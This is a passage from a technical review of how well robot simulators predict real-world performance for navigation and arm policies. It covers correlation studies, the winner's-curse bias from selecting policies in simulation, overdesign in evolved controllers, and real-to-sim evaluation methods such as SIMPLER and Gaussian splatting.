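The published results allow a rough check outside the room, because the researchers also ran the nine policies in scans of other buildings, from a collection called Gibson. SPL in those buildings has a correlation of 0.74 with SPL on the real robot under the challenge settings, but only 0.24 under the retuned settings. Both figures are very uncertain because there were only nine policies. The robot also never drove in those buildings, so the retuned scores could still be accurate for them. But a contest held in scanned buildings prompted the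 study, and there is no sign in these results that retuning would have made such a contest a better guide to results in the laboratory.

A proper test would fix the settings first, then run new policies in a new room. Without such a test, it is unknown whether the 0.875 figure would hold anywhere else. The study does show convincingly that a simulator's predictive validity can be measured and that a single collision rule can damage it.

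### The part played by appearance

The copy of the laboratory was a scan of real surfaces. In *RoboTHOR*, Deitke, Han and colleagues (2020) instead started with apartments modelled by digital artists and built some of them from movable panels and IKEA furniture. They also used a LoCoBot, but its task was to find a television using only a colour camera.

In apartments it had not seen in training, the policy succeeded from 55% of easy starting positions in simulation and 33% in reality. For medium positions the figures were 29% and 17%, and it almost never succeeded from hard ones in either setting. To separate the effect of an unfamiliar apartment from the effect of moving to the real world, the researchers trained another policy on the test apartment itself. In simulation, this policy found the television from at least 94% of starting positions at every difficulty level. In reality, it succeeded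 from all the easy positions, 83% of the medium ones and 50% of the hard ones, but took much longer routes. Its SPL fell from above 0.8 in simulation to below 0.3 in reality at every level.

Simulated and real pictures from the same spots looked much alike to people, but when the researchers passed 846 images of each kind through a standard image-recognition network, its outputs fell into two separate clusters. A policy that relies on such outputs therefore receives unfamiliar inputs on the robot even when the furniture is in the right place. The camera's angle of view also mattered. A policy trained with a 90° view and tested with the robot's 42.5° view succeeded from only 16% of easy starts and tended to rotate on the spot. Success fell to zero when software altered the robot's camera images to look simulated.

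These results don't completely isolate the effect of appearance, because wheel slip and motor errors also differed between the simulator and the real world. They also don't show whether the simulator ranks policies correctly, because the researchers ran only their best-performing type of policy on the robot.

Differences in how simulated and real images look can also make simulator scores too low. Deitke and colleagues found that an object detector trained on photographs was less accurate on simulated images than on real ones. A similar effect may explain the largest remaining errors in Kadian and colleagues' retuned simulator. All three policies that estimated depth from colour images scored 0.08 to 0.16 lower in the simulator than in reality, while the other six were within 0.04 of their real scores.

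### Tests in homes

One laboratory room with cardboard boxes is an easy place to drive. Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, took a robot called Stretch into six homes and asked it to find things such as a bed or a couch. They compared three approaches, with 60 real rollouts each:

| Approach | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a map and uses a learned policy to choose where to explore | 81% | 90% |
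| Builds a map and explores the nearest unknown area | 78% | 80% |
| One neural network from camera images to movements | 77% | 23% |

The simulator ranked the three approaches correctly, but its scores made the choice between them look almost unimportant. The first two approaches reduce the camera images to a map of objects and obstacles, which looks much the same in simulation and reality. The neural network works directly on the images, so it is fully exposed to the differences between simulated and real ones.

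The causes of failure also differed between simulation and the real world. For the approach that did best, misrecognized objects caused more than half of the simulated failures but none of the real ones. Five of its six real failures came from errors in the depth sensor, which the simulator modeled as perfect.

Before these trials, the researchers had compared four versions of the neural network in one home and a scanned copy of it. The versions succeeded in 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of simulated rollouts, and in 0%, 0%, 10% and 30% of real ones, so the simulated ranking was almost the reverse of the real one. The correlation is −0.91, though with ten real rollouts per version the differences could be partly luck. Gervet and colleagues report SRCCs of 0.20 to 0.60 for the same four versions, which look much better, but they compared individual rollouts within each version. For the two versions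 that never succeeded in reality, a Pearson correlation is undefined because the real outcomes don't vary. The values reported for those two, 0.20 and 0.30, match the share of rollouts that ended the same way in simulation and reality.

### A larger study with three robots

For *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023) ran 348 experiments, with over 110 hours on hardware. They compared five pre-trained visual representations on five tasks and three robots. These representations are networks trained on large image collections that turn a camera picture into features a policy can use.

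In their best-known result, scores on CortexBench, an existing set of simulated tasks, had a correlation of −0.475 with real results. The correlation was 0.895 when the researchers built simulated tasks to match their real tasks, with the same number of training demonstrations and the same rule for choosing the final version of a policy. This supports pairing tasks carefully, but it is not evidence about navigation, which they left out of the calculation. The 0.895 figure also pools four arm and finger tasks of very different difficulty. Calculated separately for each task from the published success rates, the correlations range from 0.66 to 0.79.

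Each point in that calculation also combines results from two policies that use the same representation, one trained and tested in simulation and the other trained and tested on the robot. When policies trained in simulation to reach a position were moved to the real arm, they never succeeded, although they had succeeded 80% to 97% of the time in simulation.

Silwal and colleagues ran the same navigation policies in an apartment and in a simulated replica of it. The robot had to find the spot shown in a photograph. The policies using the two representations that scored lowest in simulation, at 25% and 39%, each succeeded in 20% of real rollouts. The other three scored 60% or 61% in simulation but 50%, 60% and 90% in the apartment. The simulator separated weak policies from strong ones but did not distinguish among the strong ones, although ten real rollouts per policy are too few to establish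 that the policies scoring 50% and 90% really differ.

Simulated scores predicted real success even less well among eight variants of the strongest family of representations. The variant with the lowest simulated score, 47%, succeeded in 90% of real rollouts, while one that scored 75% in simulation succeeded in only 10%. The correlation across the eight is −0.33, but it is close to zero without the variant that succeeded in 10% of real rollouts. The simulated scores need some caution because the study lists different values for the same policy in different places (60% and 71% in one case).

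### Recent replications

The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) includes the SRCC among the field's measures of transfer, but there are still few new paired tests of navigation. Much of the recent work is about training. In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025) found that their policy succeeded 31 percentage points more often on a wheeled robot when trained in simulation than when trained on real data. *MolmoSpaces* covers both navigation and arms, but reports correlations with real-world results only for arm tasks.

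The closest successor to the original experiment is *EmbodiedSplat* (Chhablani, Ye and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scanned university rooms with an iPhone, taking 20 to 30 minutes per room. They then tested policies trained on general collections of scenes and policies trained further in the scanned rooms. The correlation between simulated and real success was between 0.87 and 0.97. This is encouraging because it comes from different rooms, a different task and much cheaper equipment. However, the study doesn't test Kadian and colleagues' settings, and comparing policies that had trained in a room with policies that hadn't may widen the range of scores and so raise the correlation. Simulated success also depended on how the researchers turned a scan into a 3D model. In a classroom, one policy succeeded 53% of the time in one reconstruction and 42% in another.

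Collision rules can also make simulated scores too low. In *GASE* (2026), a system for building simulators from real scenes, a navigation policy succeeded less often in simulation than on the robot, which the authors attribute to stricter collisions in the simulator.

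## Why can tuning to a simulator make real results worse?

Habitat's wall-sliding rule produced simulated scores that the real robot could not match, but it remained unclear whether learning to slide made the policies worse on the robot. Tuning a policy to a simulator can make its simulated score overstate its real one while both are still improving, and it can separately lower the real score. Overstatement is almost unavoidable because developers keep whatever scores highest in the simulator. A drop in the real score requires further conditions, and few experiments have shown such a drop.

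### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose an engineer tests 100 candidate policies in a simulator and keeps the one with the highest score. Write each candidate's simulated score as its real score plus a simulator error:

$$S_i = R_i + e_i$$

This calculation assumes that the errors average zero and are independent of the real scores, and that both follow normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_e$ of 0.10 each. The simulated scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.10^2+0.10^2} = 0.141$. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's simulated score will be about $2.51 \times 0.141 = 0.35$ above the average candidate's.

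Some of that lead is error. For normal distributions, the average error among candidates with a given simulated score $S$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid S] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(S-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score. With equal standard deviations the fraction is one half. If the average candidate succeeds 50% of the time, the winner will score about 85% in simulation and 68% in reality. The simulator is unbiased over all 100 candidates, but it overstates the winner by 18 points because a candidate with a lucky error is more likely to win.

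A paired evaluation of all 100 candidates would find a signed bias near zero and a correlation of about 0.71, but neither figure would show that the chosen policy will do worse in reality than its simulator score predicts. Running that policy again in the same simulator may not help either. It removes errors caused by too few simulated rollouts, but a wrong friction setting will raise the policy's score every time.

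The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, but so does the winner's real score:

| Candidates tested | Winner's simulated lead over the average | Winner's real lead over the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 points | 11 points |
| 100 | 35 points | 18 points |
| 1,000 | 46 points | 23 points |

Under these assumptions, searching harder in the simulator always improves real results, though by only half as much as the simulator predicts. Cases where more tuning makes real results worse must have another cause.

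### The same bias in training

Training a policy by trial and error adjusts many parameters at once, which amounts to searching a far larger set of candidates. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the resulting bias for robots whose exact physical properties are unknown. They treat properties such as mass and friction as random, draw $n$ sets of values, and train a policy on the $n$ resulting simulators. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, $J(\theta)$ its average performance over all possible physical values, and $\hat J_n(\theta)$ its average over the $n$ sampled ones. The simulation optimisation bias is

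$$b = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta} J(\theta) \;\ge\; 0$$

The bias cannot be negative. Let $\theta^*$ be the policy that is truly best. In every sample, the highest simulated score is at least as high as the simulated score of $\theta^*$. Because $\hat J_n$ is an unbiased estimate of each fixed policy's performance, the simulated score of $\theta^*$ averages to its true score over many samples. The average highest score is therefore at least as large as the true optimum. Muratore and colleagues also show that the expected highest score falls as $n$ grows, so training on more sampled simulators reduces the bias.

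The simulation optimisation bias defined by Muratore and colleagues is smaller than the winner's 18-point overstatement because it compares the winner's simulated score with the best real score that any candidate could achieve. In the example with 100 candidates, the best real score averages 25 points above the mean, so the bias is about 10 points (35 minus 25). The other 7 points are the optimality gap, the real performance lost by choosing the wrong candidate. A better simulator would recover those 7 points on the robot, whereas removing the 10-point bias would only make the forecast more accurate.

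The theory assumes that the real robot's properties come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. If every sampled simulator lets robots slide along walls, sampling more simulators will not remove the advantage of sliding.

### What makes the real score fall

More tuning can lower the real score if the simulator has rare, large errors. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug that guarantees it the highest simulated score, whatever its real quality. A search over 100 candidates has a 10% chance of including such a candidate, and a search over 1,000 has a 63% chance. With the other numbers as before, increasing the search from 100 candidates to 1,000 lowers the winner's average real lead from 16 points to about 8, because the larger search usually selects a candidate that triggers the bug.

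Training can also exploit small, common simulator errors if it can increase their effect step by step. For example, a simulator might reward speed and never let cups slip. Loosening the grip saves a little time, so training keeps loosening it. Each step raises the simulated score but makes the real robot drop more cups.

The balance between real improvement and growing error can be written down. Let $R(\theta)$ be the real score and $e(\theta)$ the simulator's error for a policy with parameters $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla$ of each gives the direction in which it rises fastest, and how steeply. A small training step of size $\eta$ follows the gradient of the simulated score, $\nabla R + \nabla e$, and changes the real score by approximately

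$$\Delta R \approx \eta\,\big(\lVert\nabla R\rVert^2 + \nabla R\cdot\nabla e\big)$$

The first term is never negative. The second is negative if the changes that increase the error also make the real robot perform worse. A policy that can barely move can still learn many things that help both in simulation and on the real robot, so the first term is large and both scores rise. Close to the best real policy, $\nabla R$ is nearly zero, and a modest slope in the error is enough to make the sum of the two terms negative. The real score can therefore rise through most of training and fall at the end, while the simulated score rises throughout.

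### Evolved controllers

Much of the experimental evidence comes from evolutionary robotics, in which an algorithm repeatedly keeps the best-scoring controllers and makes randomly altered copies of them. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested whether adding noise to a simulator keeps controllers from depending on the simulator's details. They simulated Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, using equations fitted to measurements of its sensors and motors. They evolved neural networks to avoid obstacles or drive towards a lamp, with no noise, as much noise as they had measured, or twice that much. They ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level.

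How closely real behaviour matched simulated behaviour depended on the noise level, and realistic noise gave very good results. This is early evidence that a simulator can have too little noise, since a controller evolved without noise never has to cope with unreliable readings. But the researchers scored the behaviours themselves, using subjective judgement, and they compared noise levels rather than different lengths of evolution. They also warn that Khepera is probably much easier to simulate accurately than many other robots.

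In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) evolved walking controllers for a four-legged robot in simulation, scoring each by the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best controllers averaged 1,294 mm in simulation but 411 mm on the real robot. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 mm, so some of these controllers probably walked well while others hardly moved.

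The walking pattern had only two adjustable numbers, so Mouret and colleagues could map how well different settings worked, using 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one had a single important peak. One region with high simulated scores had very poor real ones. Many controllers covered more than 900 mm in both maps, so the simulator was accurate enough for finding good walks, but choosing the highest simulated score often missed them. The researchers attribute the gap mostly to slipping feet and to unstable gaits, in which small errors in the simulated physics have large effects.

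### Robot swarms that got worse with more tuning

Researchers have compared two methods of designing software for robot swarms. EvoStick, the more flexible method, evolves a neural network that turns each robot's sensor readings directly into wheel speeds. AutoMoDe, developed by Francesca and colleagues, is more restricted because it assembles and adjusts ready-made modules. Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016) report in *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software* that the more restricted method did worse in simulation but better on real robots.

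Their explanation borrows from machine learning, where a very flexible model can fit accidental features of its training examples and then do badly on new ones. A neural network can likewise fit accidental features of a simulator more easily than a set of modules can. The comparison does not prove this, because the methods differ in more than flexibility. People wrote AutoMoDe's modules, and their knowledge of real robots may be what transfers. Birattari and colleagues call the results preliminary. *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (2016), a review, found that studies proposing new methods typically did not compare them with existing ones, so there is little other evidence to check the reversal against.

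Birattari and colleagues then ran a more direct test, varying only how long the method ran. Twenty small robots called e-pucks had to gather on either of two black circles in an arena of about 5 square metres. The score was the share of the swarm on the fuller circle after four minutes. EvoStick ran 30 times for 256 iterations. In every iteration, it tested each of 100 neural networks ten times in simulation. The researchers saved the best network after 4, 16, 64 and 256 iterations of every run, then tested each saved network once in simulation and once on the real swarm, for 120 real trials.

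Between iterations 64 and 256, average performance rose in simulation and fell in reality. Both changes were statistically significant in a test comparing networks from the same run. The researchers call this overdesign. The result is good evidence that further tuning can lower real results, because the task, robots and design method stayed the same and only the amount of tuning changed.

However, the experiment covered only one method and one task, and it doesn't show which feature of the simulator the later networks exploited. The researchers also seem to have tested the interval from 64 to 256 because the curves diverged there, which makes a significant result slightly too likely. Birattari had already found a similar effect outside robotics after tuning a search algorithm on one instance of an optimisation problem and trying it on another. Past a certain amount of tuning, the algorithm's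 solutions kept improving on the first instance but got worse on the second.

### Simpler physics, better transfer

If policies exploit details of simulated physics, removing some of those details might help. Truong and colleagues tried this with four-legged robots. Their policies used depth images to set a speed and direction once per second. In the detailed version of the training simulator, a walking controller turned each command into forces at the leg joints, and physics software calculated the results 240 times per second. The simplified version left out the leg physics and moved the robot straight to where the command would take it, unless that would cause a collision.

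The researchers then tested the policies on a Spot robot in an office lobby and in a scanned copy of the lobby. Spot's built-in controller moved the legs. Each row below covers three policies that drove the same five routes:

| Training simulator | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Habitat, detailed physics | 60% | 40% |
| iGibson, detailed physics | 20% | About 67% |
| Habitat, simplified physics | 93% | 100% |

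Policies trained in iGibson with simplified physics also succeeded on every real route. The simulated scores ranked the two groups trained with detailed physics in the wrong order, although this is uncertain because each group had only 15 real rollouts.

Truong and colleagues give two reasons for the advantage of simplified physics, the first of which is speed. In a comparison using a smaller simulated robot, the A1, three days of simplified training provided about 500 million steps of experience, while seven days of detailed training provided about 50 million. The policies with more experience had a success rate 12 percentage points higher, even when tested with detailed physics. The policies trained on detailed physics were simply undertrained, which a faster computer could fix.

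The other reason is that policies can overfit to inaccurate physics. A1 policies trained with detailed physics in Habitat succeeded 49.8% of the time in that simulator and 22.3% of the time with detailed physics in iGibson. On the real Spot, the policies trained with detailed physics moved slowly and often got stuck near obstacles. Those trained in Habitat averaged 108 actions per route, compared with 26 for policies trained in Habitat with simplified physics. The researchers suggest that fast walking was unstable in the simulator but not on the robot, so the policies had learned to move more slowly than necessary.

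These experiments do not show how much each cause contributed. A direct check would be to stop simplified training at 50 million steps and test the resulting policy on Spot. Some evidence hints that experience was not the only cause. The researchers say they trained both kinds of policy in the A1 comparison until performance stopped improving, in which case more of the same experience might not have helped much. Also, iGibson runs far more slowly than Habitat, yet among policies trained with detailed physics, those from iGibson did at least as well on Spot.

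The researchers also didn't test whether real performance fell as detailed training went on, so the result is not another case of overdesign. It supports leaving out physics that a policy doesn't need to control. Spot's manufacturer had already solved walking, and Truong and colleagues accept that tasks such as walking itself or handling objects with fingers need accurate physics.

### When both scores rise together

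Tuning in a simulator doesn't always lead to overdesign. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, trained vision-language-action models for a robot arm. They first taught each model to imitate a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations, then improved it by trial and error in simulation. During this second stage, they periodically tested saved versions of one model, π0.5, on the real arm. On both tasks they checked, picking up an object and opening a drawer, real success generally rose with simulated success.

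After imitation training alone, π0.5 opened the real drawer in 10% of 20 attempts. Further training in simulation raised its success rate to 65%. Success at picking up and placing an object rose less, from 69% to 81% over 64 attempts per version, and that increase could partly be due to chance.

This does not contradict the swarm result. A policy that opens a drawer one time in ten still has a lot to learn that works in both places, so it may be on the rising part of the curve. Shi and colleagues also kept real data in the training throughout. Their second stage minimises

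$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,L_{\text{real}}$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ falls as the simulated reward rises, $L_{\text{real}}$ measures how far the policy's actions differ from those in the real demonstrations, and $\beta$ sets the balance. When they removed $L_{\text{real}}$ from the second stage, real success at picking and placing was substantially lower. When they removed real data from both stages, it was 6.3%. The rise in both scores is therefore evidence about training with a real-world anchor, and may not hold for training in simulation alone.

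Many studies that report high correlations between simulated and real scores have a similar limitation. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, for example, measured its correlation on policies trained with real data. Those policies had not been optimised against the learned simulator, so its errors had no particular tendency to favour them. A policy trained inside the simulator could learn to exploit those errors, especially in situations missing from the simulator's training recordings. The policy's developers would therefore need to measure the correlation again, using paired simulated and real tests of policies trained that way.

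### Randomising the simulator

Varying the simulator's physical values during training makes it harder for a policy to depend on one wrong value. Muratore and colleagues tested this on two real machines, a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained with one set of values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed all but two of the ball trials and every pole trial. Policies trained with randomised values worked on the real machines in most cases. Every policy had trained with sensor noise, so the kind of noise that helped Khepera was not enough here.

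Randomisation has drawbacks. In simulated tests, one of the randomised methods performed somewhat worse under normal conditions but better under difficult ones, such as low friction. Researchers also have to decide what to vary. Jakobi later worked on hiding unreliable parts of a simulator under noise. Mouret and colleagues object that this work offered no general way to choose those parts, and that it is hard to know how to add noise for walking robots.

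Randomising a simulator may help little if it varies the wrong features. Shi and colleagues randomised the table and background textures, with 21 versions of each, and trained π0.5 without the real-data anchor. It succeeded in 10.9% of real pick-and-place attempts. The differences between simulator and reality that mattered may have been in movement, or in parts of the image that the new textures did not cover.

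### Penalising behaviour that doesn't transfer

Mouret and colleagues left their simulator unchanged and steered the search away from behaviours it simulated inaccurately. They used a transferability function, which estimates from a controller's simulated behaviour how closely the real robot will match it. The search started with a few real trials. Every 20 generations, they ran another controller on the robot, choosing the one that differed most from the others, and updated the estimate. The algorithm looked for controllers with both a high simulated score and high estimated transferability. At the end, they selected the highest-scoring controller whose estimated transferability was above a chosen limit.

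With about ten real trials, this method found controllers that walked similar distances in simulation and reality. On the robot, they walked further than the controllers from any alternative tested, including evolution directly on the robot with 20 trials and simulation followed by ten steps of adjustment on the robot. The method gives up some of the highest scores to make its predictions more reliable, and it did not find the best possible walk, which covered about 1,500 mm. The task was simple, with two parameters and many good solutions, so ten trials may be too few for a robot arm with a large neural network.

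The real-data term that Shi and colleagues use has a similar purpose but needs no robot trials during training. It uses 20 to 50 human demonstrations per task and discourages actions that differ from the ones people chose, so it could also discourage a better method that nobody demonstrated.

### Stopping early

One remedy for overdesign is to stop tuning before the real score falls. Birattari and colleagues recommend some form of early stopping, but they did not test a rule for it. In their experiments, stopping at iteration 64 would have been better than continuing to 256, but they learned this only by running the networks on real robots. The best stopping point could be different for another task.

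A developer can test several saved versions on the robot and keep the best, but choosing by real scores also tends to inflate the winner's score. Suppose five versions each have a true success rate of 50%, and each gets 20 real rollouts. The standard error of each score is about 11 percentage points, and the highest of the five scores will be about 13 points too high on average. The chosen version therefore needs new real trials to estimate its success rate.

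Muratore and colleagues propose a stopping rule that uses no real trials. They train a candidate policy on one set of randomised simulators and several reference policies on other sets. If the references do much better than the candidate on their own simulators, the candidate has probably overfitted, and the algorithm starts again with more simulators. It stops when a statistical upper limit on the candidate's shortfall drops below a threshold. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) contrasts this approach with the SRCC, which requires real rollouts. Without real trials, the rule can detect overfitting to particular simulated values but not a mistake that all the simulators share. The experiments with the ball and the pole are better evidence for randomisation than for the stopping rule, since they included another randomised method, and randomised policies in general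 transferred in most cases.

### Keeping one simulator for testing

A second simulator that wasn't used in training can provide a more independent check, but its value depends on whether it has the same errors as the first. If the two simulators' errors are equally large and have correlation $\rho$, the second will overstate the winner's score by $\rho$ times as much as the first does. In the example with 100 candidates, the winner scored 85% in the first simulator and 68% in reality. A second simulator with unrelated errors would give about 68% on average, and one with $\rho = 0.5$ would give about 77%.

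Truong and colleagues' results give some support to this check. Policies trained with detailed physics did much worse when moved between Habitat and iGibson, which was a warning of trouble before anyone used the real robot. But both simulators use the Bullet physics software, so they probably share some errors that moving between them can't expose. The check can also reject useful policies, since those trained in iGibson with detailed physics did poorly in both simulators yet completed about two-thirds of the real routes. And if developers keep revising a policy until it passes in the second simulator, they are tuning it to that simulator as well.

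## How well do simulators of robot arms predict real success rates?

Unlike navigating robots, which mostly have to avoid touching things, robot arms have to grip and move them, so small errors in simulated motion can turn a success into a failure. Several groups have built arm simulators specifically to test policies trained on real data, and many report correlations of about 0.9 between simulated and real results. A later comparison with newer policies found lower correlations, and how far to rely on the high ones depends partly on why the results differ.

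### Building a test from real recordings

One example of a real-to-sim test is SIMPLER, a simulator built by Li and colleagues. They wanted it to be just realistic enough that a policy that did better in the simulator would also do better on the real robot, so they did not try to copy the real workspace exactly. They concentrated on how the arm moves and what its camera sees, and covered two common research set-ups, Google's robot and the WidowX arm.

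A policy tells the arm where to move its gripper, and a controller turns each command into forces at the joints. The simulated controller has a stiffness setting for how hard a joint pulls towards its target and a damping setting for how strongly it resists fast movement. When the researchers copied these settings from the real controller and replayed the commands from a real demonstration, the simulated arm drifted off course and missed a can that the real arm had picked up.

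They therefore fitted the settings to existing recordings of real demonstrations, which contain both the commands and the resulting gripper positions. They replayed the commands in simulation, with nothing correcting the arm along the way, and compared the two paths. Let $x_i$ be the real gripper position at step $i$, $x'_i$ the simulated one, and $\theta_i$ the angle between the real and simulated gripper orientations. The fit minimises

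$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert x_i - x'_i\rVert + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_i$$

over the stiffness and damping settings, where $T$ is the number of steps. The researchers searched in three rounds, each over a narrower range of values. This took no new time on the robot.

For the camera view, the researchers took the first frame of a real test video, erased the robot and the movable objects with an image-editing tool, and used the result as the background. The simulator draws only the robot and the objects, which software then pastes on top. The researchers also projected photographs of real objects onto the simulated ones and recoloured the arm. Because the real Google arm changes colour slightly as it moves, they ran each policy with four versions of the arm's colours and averaged the results.

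SIMPLER modeled physical properties only roughly. It estimated objects' weights from typical material densities, looked up with a search engine or a language model, and set friction by material type. It covers almost only rigid objects, and its backdrop works only with a stationary camera.

### What SIMPLER predicted

The main test on the Google robot used six policies and three kinds of task: picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing drawers. The researchers compared SIMPLER with validation error, a shortcut that needs no simulator. It measures how far a policy's actions differ from a human demonstrator's in recordings that the policy has not trained on. They also tried a version of SIMPLER that randomises the scene's appearance instead of matching it:

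| Way of predicting real results | Average MMRV (lower is better) | Average Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Validation error | 0.375 | 0.308 |
| SIMPLER, randomised appearance | 0.143 | 0.778 |
| SIMPLER, matched appearance | 0.056 | 0.924 |

The researchers calculated these figures within each task and then averaged them, so differences in difficulty between tasks did not inflate the correlation. Validation error is probably a poor predictor because it checks one action at a time. A policy can stay close to the demonstrator's actions at every recorded step and still fail on its own, when small errors lead it into situations that the recordings don't contain. Randomising the scene can help in training but was less useful in testing, because it made the images less like the real ones and affected some policies much more than others.

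The choice of policies made the test easier. Three of the six were saved versions of one policy, RT-1, including one from the very beginning of its training, which any reasonable simulator should rank near the bottom. Testing only six policies also leaves a lot of uncertainty. For moving one object near another, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.855, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.98 using Fisher's formula.

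Other experiments also support SIMPLER. On average, unfamiliar patterned table surfaces lowered success by 25% in real trials and 24% in simulation, while plain-coloured ones lowered it by 4% and 2%. The researchers also found that the simulated arm's colours strongly affected a policy called Octo-Base, which never succeeded with the original arm texture but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the matched versions. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less affected. When they then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success again fell more than RT-1-X's. Because the simulated result came first, the researchers could not have adjusted the simulator to fit the real one.

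Li and colleagues changed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. On the can task, two less accurate sets of controller settings raised the MMRV from 0.031 to 0.070 and 0.100. Changes to the can's weight, the fingers' grip and the drawers' friction altered success rates by up to 15%, but the simulator still ranked the policies well.

The results for appearance were less straightforward. Using three policies on the drawer tasks, the researchers combined the real backdrop, matched drawer textures and matched robot colours in different ways:

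| What matched reality | MMRV | Average gap between simulated and real success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.087 | 27 points |
| Backdrop only | 0.087 | 20 points |
| Drawer and robot, without the backdrop | 0.087 | 33 points |
| Backdrop and drawer, without the robot | 0.142 | 25 points |
| All three | 0.050 | 14 points |

Matching the backdrop and drawer but not the robot made the ranking worse than matching nothing. The researchers suspect that mixing realistic and unrealistic parts in a scene disrupts the policies. With only three policies, though, one pair swapping places in the ranking can produce a difference this large, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. The table does show that making one more part of a simulator realistic doesn't always improve its predictions. Even with everything matched, simulated success rates differed from real ones by 14 points on average, a substantial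 error for anyone who needs to know how often the robot will succeed.

### Scenes reconstructed from video

Many newer policies use a camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the gripper, so a fixed photograph can't serve as the backdrop. *PolaRiS* instead reconstructs the whole scene with Gaussian splatting. Someone films the workspace for two to five minutes, and software fits many small, coloured, partly transparent discs to the video until they reproduce its frames. The software can then draw the discs from any viewpoint, including the wrist camera's.

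The software also derives solid surfaces from the discs so a physics engine can calculate collisions. It attaches the robot's discs to the corresponding parts of the arm, and a separate model generates the movable objects from photographs. A new scene takes under 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

Even in the reconstructed scenes, simulated scores for policies trained only on real data correlated too weakly with real scores to rank the policies accurately. To find out why, the researchers ran hybrid trials with one policy on three tasks. When the policy saw real camera images while the real arm copied the simulated arm's movements, its success did not fall. When it saw simulated images while the arm moved as it does in reality, its success fell by about 25%. The images were therefore the larger problem, perhaps because the lighting was slightly different and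 shadows were missing. However, the trials with simulated arm movement still used real objects, so they don't show that the simulator models contact with objects accurately.

The remedy was to train the policies a little more on a mix of 90% real and 10% simulated data. The simulated data came from about 350 demonstrations in 15 other scenes, which shared no objects with the test scenes. It was meant to adapt the policies to simulated images, not to teach them the test tasks.

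The researchers compared simulation with reality in six scenes at two universities, using 20 real and 50 simulated rollouts per policy in each scene. They gave partial credit for stages such as reaching and lifting. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 and was at least 0.81 in every scene. Simulated scores also correlated at 0.98 with results from RoboArena, a real-world comparison of robot policies run at many sites.

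These results are good, but they come from only five policies. Fisher's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.72 to 1.00 for the correlation of 0.98, and −0.25 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.81. The agreement across six scenes is more reassuring than any single figure, though all six used the same policies. RoboArena also includes soft objects and complicated contact that the simulated scenes leave out, so the agreement with it may mean that some policies are better at nearly everything, rather than that the simulator would predict performance on those harder tasks.

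*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* covers soft objects, which are among the harder ones to simulate. It models each object as many small masses joined by springs. Software adjusts the springs until the simulated object moves like the real one in a video of a person handling it. The simulated gripper holds objects by friction, whereas in the simulator of Nishizawa and colleagues they stick to the fingers. Another step corrects the colours of the phone scan to match the robot's cameras.

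The researchers tested saved versions of four types of policy, with no extra training on simulated data. They repeated the comparison without each correction and with IsaacLab, a general-purpose simulator:

| Simulator | Packing a plush toy | Threading a rope through a clip | Pushing a T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
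| Without fitted physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| IsaacLab | not tested | 0.237 | 0.649 |

For the toy, which has to fit entirely into a small box, wrong physics lowered the Pearson correlation most. For the block, wrong colours mattered far more than wrong physics, since the policy has to judge the block's position from images. This helps explain why SIMPLER could use rough estimates of weight and friction. Its tasks were simple and involved rigid objects, so those values had little effect on how the policies ranked. The comparison with IsaacLab is less informative because the same researchers configured both simulators. In IsaacLab, they had to model the rope as a chain of rigid links and could not get the toy to behave stably.

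The soft-object simulator also tracked training progress. For one type of policy on the toy task, success peaked after 5,000 training steps and had fallen considerably by 7,000, both in simulation and on the real arm. A developer could have used the simulator to choose when to stop training. However, several of the data points come from the same training run, and each has only 16 to 27 real rollouts.

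### Video models as simulators

A video model can replace the physics engine by generating what the cameras would see next. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) further trained Google's Veo 2 video model on robot recordings. The model receives the current images from four cameras and the policy's planned arm movements, and generates the resulting video. The policy then chooses its next movements based on the generated images, and the cycle repeats.

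Researchers used a video model to simulate eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy, which controls a two-armed robot, on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulation started from the real robot's first camera images and lasted eight seconds, and a person judged whether it succeeded. The simulated success rates ranked the eight versions accurately and had a strong linear relation to the real rates. They could help a developer choose between versions, but they understated how often each would work.

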